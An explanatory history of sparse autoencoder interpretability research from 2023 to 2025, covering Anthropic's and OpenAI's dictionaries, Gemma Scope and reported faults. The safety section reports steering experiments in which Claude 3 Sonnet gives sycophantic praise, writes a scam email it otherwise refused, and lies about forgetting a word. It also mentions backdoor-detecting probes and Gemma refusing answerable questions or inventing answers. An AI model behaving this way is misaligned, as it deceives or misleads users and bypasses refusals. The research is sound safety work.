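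The agenda also proposed extending the method with transcoders, which would describe how latents in one layer produce those in the next. Researchers could then run a "decompiled" version of the network entirely in terms of latents. Further SAEs might group the connections into circuits, and language models could describe the parts. Sharkey estimated that a community of researchers might improve SAEs within a year, decompile networks within eighteen months and identify circuits within two years.

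Applications were the last of his five objectives, though work on them could begin after six months. They included better probes, better steering vectors and evaluations of models for hidden dangers. Researchers could already compare the probes and steering vectors with existing methods in April 2024, without waiting for decompiled networks.

One of the readers who objected at the time thought the agenda assumed that SAEs already worked, though the evidence did not show this, and asked for a downstream task that would demonstrate that they did. He thought the broader ambition was a decent bet but gave it only about a 5% chance of full success before AI greatly sped up the research. He also worried that many people thought the field was "much further along than it actually is". Sharkey replied that SAEs were the best method available for his purpose and that science often progresses with imperfect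 methods.

A second reader disputed that SAEs give shorter descriptions at all, since they use fewer parts per input but need many more parts overall. For example, each SAE in Bloom's release has about 38 million weights (2 × 768 × 24,576), so the twelve together have about 450 million, while GPT-2 Small itself has about 124 million. Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network's behaviour over a whole dataset, which is much larger than the network. A long dictionary can still shorten that description if the same latents recur across many texts. The reader replied that this depends on how one defines a part and when one counts it as active, and Sharkey agreed that he had no formal definition.

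In Anthropic's April update, Tom Henighan made a different argument that would hold even if superposition, the theory behind SAEs, were false. Sadi Carnot worked out principles of heat engines that are still valid using the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Henighan suggested that superposition might likewise be "correct enough" to produce practical gains in safety. But Carnot's principles can be tested on engines without believing in caloric, and in early 2024 SAEs had few results that could be tested independently of superposition.

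### Why the effort collected here

SAEs gave researchers metrics to improve. Anthropic wrote that once it had chosen a loss, it could treat dictionary learning as a standard machine learning problem, and it looked for changes that lowered the loss by at least 1%. A fellow with a few months could propose a new penalty, train some SAEs and report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The researchers knew that these metrics were only proxies for their goals. Anthropic said that its training work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about". The metrics could also be unstable. Halving the number of latents and training for twice as long sometimes cut L0 by 30% while changing reconstruction error by less than 1%.

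The results were also easy to show. Bloom illustrated his release with a latent that promotes the first names of presidents and another that fires on thanks and apologies, and Neuronpedia gave every latent a shareable link. Bloom warned that the strongest examples on a dashboard can be "very misleading", so he suggested looking for such cases as a beginner's project.

SAE work was easy to start, had clear metrics and produced attractive examples, all of which is documented. The claim that these advantages drew people to SAEs is an inference. It fits the kind of work participants produced, though they mostly gave scientific reasons for their choice. Someone joining the field in April 2024 could download an SAE, follow a tutorial and find a mentor who worked on the method. Comparing an SAE with a probe required choosing a task, collecting labels and tuning the probe, and no equivalent set of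 tools existed for this.

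## OpenAI and Anthropic apply the method to production models, May and June 2024

Until spring 2024, published work on SAEs covered language models much smaller than the ones companies were selling. The method might have failed on large models, either because SAEs became too hard to train or because large models represent things differently. Anthropic reported applying SAEs to a commercial model on 21 May, and OpenAI did the same on 6 June.

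### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic had released in March. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. They also suspected that models spread some features over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so it should combine the parts of a feature that those layers contribute.

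They trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire once in ten million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The squared reconstruction error was therefore at most 35% of the activations' total variation around their mean.

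Training an SAE with 34 million latents takes too much compute to repeat with different settings, so the team chose the settings by extrapolation. With the other settings fixed, compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so the same amount can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of latents and steps and noted which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same factor. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these curves to set the length of the largest run and to narrow down its learning rate.

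The curves predict the SAE's own training loss, which Templeton and colleagues called a "useful proxy" for interpretability. But they had also found that replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function improved their proxy metrics while making the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

### What the latents responded to

The best-known latent fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

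The team narrowed down the interpretation of another latent by testing it on different inputs. It fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program, so it might have represented Python, typos or errors. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on a typo in English prose. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. To test this, they set the latent to three times its maximum while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the corrected code would have given.

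Abstract concepts, unlike the Arabic script in the 2023 paper, have no simple rule to check against. The team therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each latent's description fitted the text on which it fired. For four latents with straightforward interpretations, the text that produced strong activations fitted the description very well. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Testing whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present proved harder, and the paper has only basic checks for this.

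The team also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly easier to interpret on average. For 82% of the latents they examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the dictionary did not simply reproduce the neurons.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency of roughly

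1 / (number of living latents)

With 12 million living latents, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents. The reconstruction can still contain information about a narrow concept that has no latent of its own, since several broader latents can together specify it. But the rule makes it harder to list every dangerous feature, because the rare ones would be the last to get their own latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and expected that finding them all with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

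### Latents inside a chain of inference

The team also used latents to look at intermediate steps. To complete "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model has to get from the player to California and then to Sacramento. The researchers estimated each latent's contribution to preferring "Sacramento" over "Albany" with

contribution ≈ f × (d · g)

where f is the latent's strength, d its direction and g the gradient, which tells how the preference changes as the activation moves. They then checked the estimates by setting each active latent to zero. The five latents with the largest effects tracked Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

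A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would probably have missed some of these latents. The Lakers latent, for example, ranked 70th by activation. Across the two prompts the team examined fully, a latent's activation correlated at only 0.12 with the effect of removing it, compared with 0.81 for its estimated contribution. The team called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and the same analysis found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

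### Safety-relevant latents and the authors' warnings

Much of the paper concerns latents related to possible harms, including security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias and biological weapons. The team tested many of them by clamping, which means holding one latent at a chosen strength c while the model runs. The new activation is

x′ = x + (c − f)d

The part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays the same, so the edit changes x along only one direction. Interesting effects usually required setting the latent above its maximum on the training data, often to five or ten times that value. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

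When the researchers set a latent for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum activation, the model's reply to a user who claimed to have invented "stop and smell the roses" called him an unmatched genius. When they set a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. The researchers also asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do. Normally it replied that it had forgotten the word. They found that a latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when they raised its activation, the model replied that it could not forget the word and stated it.

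That last case is the closest the paper comes to a safety application, but it uses only one prompt, chosen because it reliably produced an untrue answer. The team did not measure how often the latent activates on honest answers, which anyone using it as a lie detector would need to know.

Templeton and colleagues were not surprised that such latents existed, since the model's training data included many stories about betrayal and killer robots. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They also cautioned that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful.

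### The comparison with steering vectors

The paper includes a small test comparing clamping with a simpler method, steering vectors. The team chose seven concepts for which clamping had worked and the latent could be found quickly from one or two examples. They built a steering vector for each concept by subtraction, using similar examples, and tuned its strength by hand. The vector worked about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent steered the model usefully.

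The setup favored SAEs because the team selected cases where the latent had already succeeded and gave the other method very few examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that with more data, other ways of building vectors might do as well or better. They argued that a dictionary needs to be trained only once and covers millions of concepts, including ones nobody would have thought to look for. That is a reasonable argument for using SAEs to explore a model, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to detect or steer a concept someone has already named.

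Templeton and colleagues did not compare their latents with linear probes for detection, although probes were an obvious baseline. Other work at Anthropic that year, with some of the same authors, had used linear probes to detect models trained to misbehave on a trigger. Templeton and colleagues listed how latents relate to those probe directions among the questions for future study.

### OpenAI's rule for choosing active latents

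Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They took these from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They also replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013:

f = TopK(E(x − c))

TopK keeps the k largest of the encoder's readings and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the readings are 4.1, 0.3, 2.7 and 1.9, the latents become 4.1, 0, 2.7 and 0. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the survivors, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone:

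loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK lets the researcher set L0 directly, since it equals k, instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the strengths towards zero. Gao and colleagues checked this by re-fitting the strengths of the active latents in trained SAEs. The strengths rose on average in the older design, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but TopK showed no such bias. At the same sparsity, TopK also reconstructed activations better than the older design, and its lead grew with dictionary size.

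TopK's main drawback is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. A threshold for each latent, as in the JumpReLU design that Google DeepMind later adopted, lets the number vary. TopK dictionaries also adapt to the k used in training, so reconstruction gets substantially worse if many more latents are active later. Training on two values of k at once mostly solved this, but made reconstruction slightly less accurate at the original k.

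### Keeping latents alive

Dead latents waste compute, and the problem grows with the dictionary. In OpenAI's tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died.

Gao and colleagues used two remedies for dead latents. At the start of training, they set each latent's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, so that it responds to the direction it writes. They also added a second loss, which trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left over from the normal reconstruction. Anthropic's ghost gradients had the same aim.

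Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, which left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's dictionary had at twice the size.

### How far more latents would help

OpenAI fitted scaling laws too, but its researchers objected to choosing the size of a dictionary by the lowest loss for a given budget. A language model's predictions are what people want from it, whereas people want an SAE for its latents, and a larger dictionary can lower the error without having better ones. So they also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, they fitted this formula for the final error with n latents in total and k active:

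error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second does not depend on n. For k = 32, the second term is about 0.20, so if the formula holds, even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active latents would miss about a fifth of the variation. With 16 million latents, the total error is about 0.30.

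The remaining 0.10 falls by only about 11% each time the dictionary doubles, so halving it takes roughly 70 times as many latents. The number of tokens needed to finish training also grows, approximately as n^0.65 for n latents, so the halving would require on the order of a thousand times the compute. Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from unstructured noise in the activations or from structure of another kind. Missing noise would matter little, but if the floor comes from structure that sparse sums of directions cannot capture, the superposition hypothesis is an incomplete account of what the model represents.

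They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding latents reduces the error more slowly for these models. So the method works on large models, but producing a dictionary of a given quality takes more compute as models grow.

### Lost performance as pretraining compute

The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the usual measure. This measure overstates the quality of SAEs trained on the residual stream, because its baseline replaces activations with zeros, and doing that to the residual stream greatly increases the model's loss.

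Gao and colleagues also proposed measuring an SAE's reconstruction error in terms of pretraining compute. A language model's prediction loss falls predictably with more compute in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, so each level of loss corresponds to an amount of compute. The researcher replaces the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measures the higher loss, and calculates how much compute would train an ordinary model to that loss. For GPT-4 with the 16-million dictionary, the result was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

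The two figures describe the same SAE but differ so much because loss changes slowly with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss only 12% higher. That increase is tiny compared with the damage from substituting zeros, but it is still a large drop in model quality. The compute figure therefore gives a better sense of how much an analyst would miss by studying the reconstruction instead of the model. It does not show which abilities suffer, since it averages over all text, and it does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of the model's features.

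### Other measures of quality

Gao and colleagues proposed three further tests, which they ran mainly on GPT-2 Small.

For the probe test, the researchers collected 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. A good dictionary should have a single latent that predicts the labels well for a concept they expect to find, so for each task they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and recorded the best one. The best latents easily outperformed single coordinates of the residual stream.

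The explanation test addresses a flaw in auto-interpretation, which can give high scores to explanations that are too broad. OpenAI's earlier work had found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" scores well because it covers every case in which the unit fires, even though it wrongly predicts that the unit fires on all other uses of the word. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both what share of real activations an explanation predicts and what share of its predictions are correct. Using GPT-4 for this was too expensive, so they used an automatic method that describes latents as short patterns of tokens and cannot express anything abstract.

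The last test measures how widely a latent affects the output. The researchers set a latent to zero, recorded the changes Δ in the scores of all possible next tokens, over several positions, and computed

(sum of |Δ|)² / (sum of Δ²)

The result is 1 if only one score changes and 4 if four scores change equally. By this measure, latents affected 10–14% of all the scores, while coordinates of the residual stream affected about 60%.

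Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Increasing the number of active latents improved the probe results and narrowed the effects on the output but made the explanations worse, so the tests could not determine how sparse an SAE should be.

The baselines were mostly other SAE designs, plus single coordinates of the residual stream. The probe test used labelled tasks, so it came close to the comparison that nobody had published. But the paper's main text includes no results on these tasks for a linear probe, which combines all the coordinates, and no comparison with steering vectors. Gao and colleagues left three topics for future work: steering, anomaly detection, and which metrics predict usefulness in applications.

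### What the public saw

The week it published its paper, Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of Claude with the bridge latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend $10 would be told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and a user who asked for a love story would get one about a car longing to cross it. In the paper, the model described itself as the bridge when the latent was set to ten times its maximum. The blogger Simon Willison (2024) thought the public model had gone offline after about 24 hours.

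Golden Gate Claude let people with no technical background see that the latent's direction affects what the model writes. The demonstration did not establish that an SAE was needed to find that direction, because researchers had already steered models with vectors made by subtracting activations, and Anthropic's comparison did not include the bridge among its seven concepts.

Press coverage made stronger claims. The podcast description for Hard Fork's *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) called the experiment "a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work". The Decoder covered OpenAI's paper in similar terms in *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* described OpenAI as "closer to cracking the mystery", though the article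 explained that finding features is only one step towards interpreting a model.

The companies' own claims were narrower. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many latents were still hard to interpret, that some fired with no clear pattern, and that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. The two papers established that SAEs can be trained on commercial models and that at least some of the latents are readable and affect the output. Outsiders could browse examples from both dictionaries, but they could not run the missing comparisons because they had no access to the models' activations.

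### OpenAI after the paper

OpenAI's project came from its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both are authors of the paper, and Willison (2024) pointed out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that both had left the company within the month before it appeared. The remaining researchers finished the work with support from David Farhi, whom they thank in the acknowledgements. OpenAI released its training code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer for the latents. The company said it hoped the latents would be useful for monitoring and steering in the short term, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models.

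## Gemma Scope and other public releases, July 2024 onward

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the activations of their commercial models private, so outside researchers continued to use SAEs for GPT-2 Small and other small models. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of language models that anyone can download and run. These SAEs used a new design called JumpReLU. The team had developed it in two steps while trying to fix shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty causes SAEs to underestimate latent strengths.

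### Gated SAEs

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated the encoder's two jobs by giving each latent two readings of the activation:

gᵢ = eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

mᵢ = sᵢ eᵢ · (x − c) + b′ᵢ

The gate g decides whether the latent is active, and m sets its strength:

fᵢ = max(mᵢ, 0) if gᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

Both readings use the same encoder direction eᵢ and differ only in their offsets and the scale factor sᵢ, so the design adds just two numbers per latent. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate:

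loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of the positive gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is the reconstruction obtained by using the positive gate readings as strengths. Without this last term, the gate would get no training signal for reconstruction, because it affects x̂ only through a yes-or-no decision. The penalty still shrinks the gate readings, but they no longer set the strengths in x̂. The last term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken readings can't distort the learned directions.

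The team tested the design on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. A gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train, so the team compared it with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more latents. The gated SAEs still reconstructed activations better at any given sparsity, and at many places in the models they achieved the same loss recovered with half as many active latents.

Shrinkage disappeared, but fixing it explained only a small part of the gain. In the one-layer model, the team kept an ordinary SAE's directions and corrected only the strengths. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that the L1 penalty had harmed the directions more than the strengths.

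Gated latents were not clearly easier to interpret. Raters scored 342 latents 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the confidence interval reached down to zero. The conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that all the raters were authors or their colleagues, and that better reconstruction does not necessarily make an SAE more useful for downstream tasks.

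### JumpReLU

Because g and m read the same direction, the gate opens exactly when m exceeds a fixed value, b′ᵢ − sᵢbᵢ. A gated SAE is therefore equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the second reading and trained the thresholds directly:

zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

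Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of about 3 when its feature is present and about 0.5 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU outputs the false 0.5. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes this error but also reduces the true value to 2.5, which is shrinkage again. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs 3 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

The loss penalises the number of active latents, with no L1 term:

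loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The count itself gives no gradient, but the team found one by looking at the average loss over many tokens, which changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off only on tokens where its reading was just above θ. The slope of the average loss is therefore

slope = (C − λ) × p

where C is the average rise in squared error from switching off a latent that reads exactly θ, and p is how densely readings cluster there. If C is smaller than λ, raising the threshold pays off. Training estimates the slope from tokens whose readings fall within a narrow window around θ. Every other part of the SAE learns from reconstruction error alone, as in TopK, so the strengths don't shrink.

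Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs by training dictionaries of 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and as well as or slightly better than TopK. The researchers called it a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it was also more efficient to train.

Five raters examined 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable. Automated scores were also similar, but this test was easier than the one Cunningham and colleagues had used, because the language model predicted activations on the same text it had used to write its explanation. An untrained SAE with random weights scored much lower than the trained ones but still clearly above zero. Anthropic's researchers had reported a similar result in June on their website, Transformer Circuits.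 They scored 100 latents from different training runs without knowing which run each came from and found no discernible difference. By mid-2024, new designs were improving reconstruction without making latents noticeably more interpretable.

### What Gemma Scope contained

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The two models have 68 layers in total, and the team trained at least two dictionary sizes at each of the three places in a layer, which makes at least 408 SAEs. The team also released versions with different sparsity levels, so the full count is over 2,000. The release also includes SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the 9B chat model.

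Most Gemma Scope dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and the largest have about a million. Their combined total of more than 30 million is hard to compare with Anthropic's largest single dictionary, which is close to that size, because the total adds up separate dictionaries for different layers and sizes. Lieberum and colleagues warned that many of these latents probably overlap.

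The team trained the smallest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the largest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, and those for the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20,000 tebibytes). The team saved the activations to retrain SAEs with different settings. It calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

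### Two statements about compute

Lieberum and colleagues reported using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gave a consistent figure of about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), its technical report, so its training took about

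6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

and 15% of that is about 6.5 × 10²². OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and 6.5 × 10²² is 21% of it.

The 15% leaves out the compute for what the announcement calls distillation labels. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that the 9B model learned to match the 27B model's predictions. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the 27B model labelled all 8 trillion tokens, the labels took another 4.3 × 10²³ operations. Adding this to the 9B model's training compute would roughly halve the percentage.

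### How the team measured quality

Lieberum and colleagues measured sparsity with L0. They measured reconstruction mainly by the increase in the language model's prediction loss, without the comparison with zeroed activations that had inflated earlier scores. They also used the fraction of variance unexplained. For interpretability, they reused the human and automated ratings from the JumpReLU study.

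Replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss most on multilingual text, which Lieberum and colleagues attributed to training data that was mostly English. SAEs trained on the 9B base model also worked on its chat version. They raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though they lagged further behind in variance explained. The team suggested that chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a base-model SAE could miss features specific to chat and still score well on loss.

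The Gemma Scope team also trained one set of transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. At equal sparsity, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did, the opposite of an earlier result on GPT-2 Small. The team listed several possible reasons, including errors in its own code.

None of these measurements compared SAEs with another method on a downstream task. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was "no consensus" on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and the JumpReLU paper had already cautioned that its ratings might not reflect usefulness.

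### Llama Scope and later suites

In October 2024, another group released Llama Scope, with 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that Llama Scope was trained on a public text collection, while Gemma Scope was trained on proprietary text. Outsiders could therefore use Gemma Scope's SAEs but not repeat their training exactly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs, also trained on proprietary text, for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models.

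| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Places in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same, plus transcoders | Residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU | TopK | TopK |
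| Training text | Proprietary | Public | Proprietary |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* adds SAEs trained on public text for the chat versions of Qwen3. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Recruitment and testing

Gemma Scope made SAE research more attractive, as its team intended. In July 2024, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* invited researchers to apply for the SAEs before the public release, which came with a tutorial and a demo on Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Later work also used the SAE design. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which argues that latents are better than neurons for analysing what a model knows, cites the Gemma Scope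 paper for its JumpReLU SAEs. But fellows and lab teams had already turned to SAEs by spring 2024, so the release wasn't why they first chose the method, though it gave them a larger model to work on.

In the paper's list of open problems, Nanda also asked people to test the method. The list included improving performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines" and comparing SAE steering with steering vectors. Under "Red-teaming SAEs", he asked whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model.

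Researchers used the SAEs for both kinds of work. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso, two of Gemma Scope's beta testers, found latents that indicate whether Gemma recognises a person or thing it is asked about. Steering with these latents could make the chat model refuse questions it could answer, or make up answers to questions it would otherwise have declined. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope to compare classifiers built on latents with ordinary probes, and Stanford researchers used it in their AxBench benchmark to compare SAE steering with simpler methods. Neither group found a consistent advantage for SAEs. Two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope.

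Public weights also let outsiders repeat basic measurements. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-measured SAEs from several public suites on Wikipedia text. The Llama Scope SAEs it tested, with around 30 active latents per token, left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained. At layer 16, increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 latents reduced the unexplained share only from 37% to 32%.

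Before Gemma Scope, an outsider who wanted to compare SAEs with probes on a model of this size usually had to train the SAEs first. If the SAEs lost, their supporters could blame poor training. Gemma Scope removed much of the expense of training and made that explanation less plausible, because its SAEs came from a well-funded team that wanted the method to work. This is strong evidence that the release helped the field reconsider SAEs as well as keeping people working on them.

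Google DeepMind could have compared latents with a linear probe on a labelled task without the full suite, because the JumpReLU experiments had already produced dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues wanted dictionaries for every layer for circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the whole model. They used the equivalent of a fifth of GPT-3's training compute for this before the team had published the smaller comparison.

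## Faults reported while adoption grew, late 2023 to early 2025

People who were building the tools reported many of the first faults. Joseph Bloom, who published the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, helped write three of the reports described here, and Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey helped write one of them.

Bad results from an SAE are hard to interpret because the fault may lie in its training or in the theory behind SAEs. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) reported that a model did worse on standard benchmarks when it used reconstructed activations. The SAEs might be badly trained, or they might need more active latents. Part of the signal might also be too dense for a sparse code, or the basic assumptions might be wrong "on some level", which better training would not fix.

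### Errors worse than noise

On 29 March 2024, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested how much an SAE's errors matter to the model. A reconstruction x̂ lies at some distance from the true activation x. Gurnee chose a random point at the same distance from x, put each of the two into the model in turn, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved:

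KL = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q)

P is a token's original probability and Q is its probability after the substitution. Gurnee used Bloom's SAEs and two million tokens of text. In the residual stream, the reconstruction moved the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as far as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over a passage did not explain it either, since the gap remained when Gurnee altered a single token. Loss recovered can miss this kind of damage because it depends only on the probability of the correct next token. A reconstruction that preserves that probability gets a perfect score even if every other probability changes.

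Gurnee did not know the cause, but the direction of the errors may partly explain it. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so on average 1/768 of a random error's squared length lies along any one direction. But when an SAE misses a feature, the error lies along that feature's direction, which the model probably uses. If this is right, Gurnee's result shows that SAEs leave out features the model needs, but it does not show that the latents they do learn are wrong.

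In October 2024, Engels and colleagues published *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, which examined the difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones. The researchers suggested that the SAE itself introduces some of the error. If so, a larger dictionary would not necessarily remove that part. This is consistent with OpenAI's scaling formula, in which part of the error doesn't depend on dictionary size.

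The most direct way to address the problem Gurnee reported was to stop training SAEs on reconstruction error alone. Dan Braun and his co-authors did this two months after Gurnee's post, with the end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), but Gemma Scope and Llama Scope kept the ordinary reconstruction objective.

### Splitting and recombining

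Bricken and colleagues reported feature splitting when they presented the method in October 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting is harmless if a larger dictionary only shows the same features in more detail, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a definitive list of features, because the entries depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

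Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether size alone explains the differences between SAEs. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. They found both kinds in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the larger ones used some of their extra latents for information the smaller ones already covered.

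Some latents in the larger SAEs also resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAEs had combined features. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a latent for each combination, so that only one latent needs to be active. The nine-latent code is sparser, but it hides that the model represents colour and shape separately.

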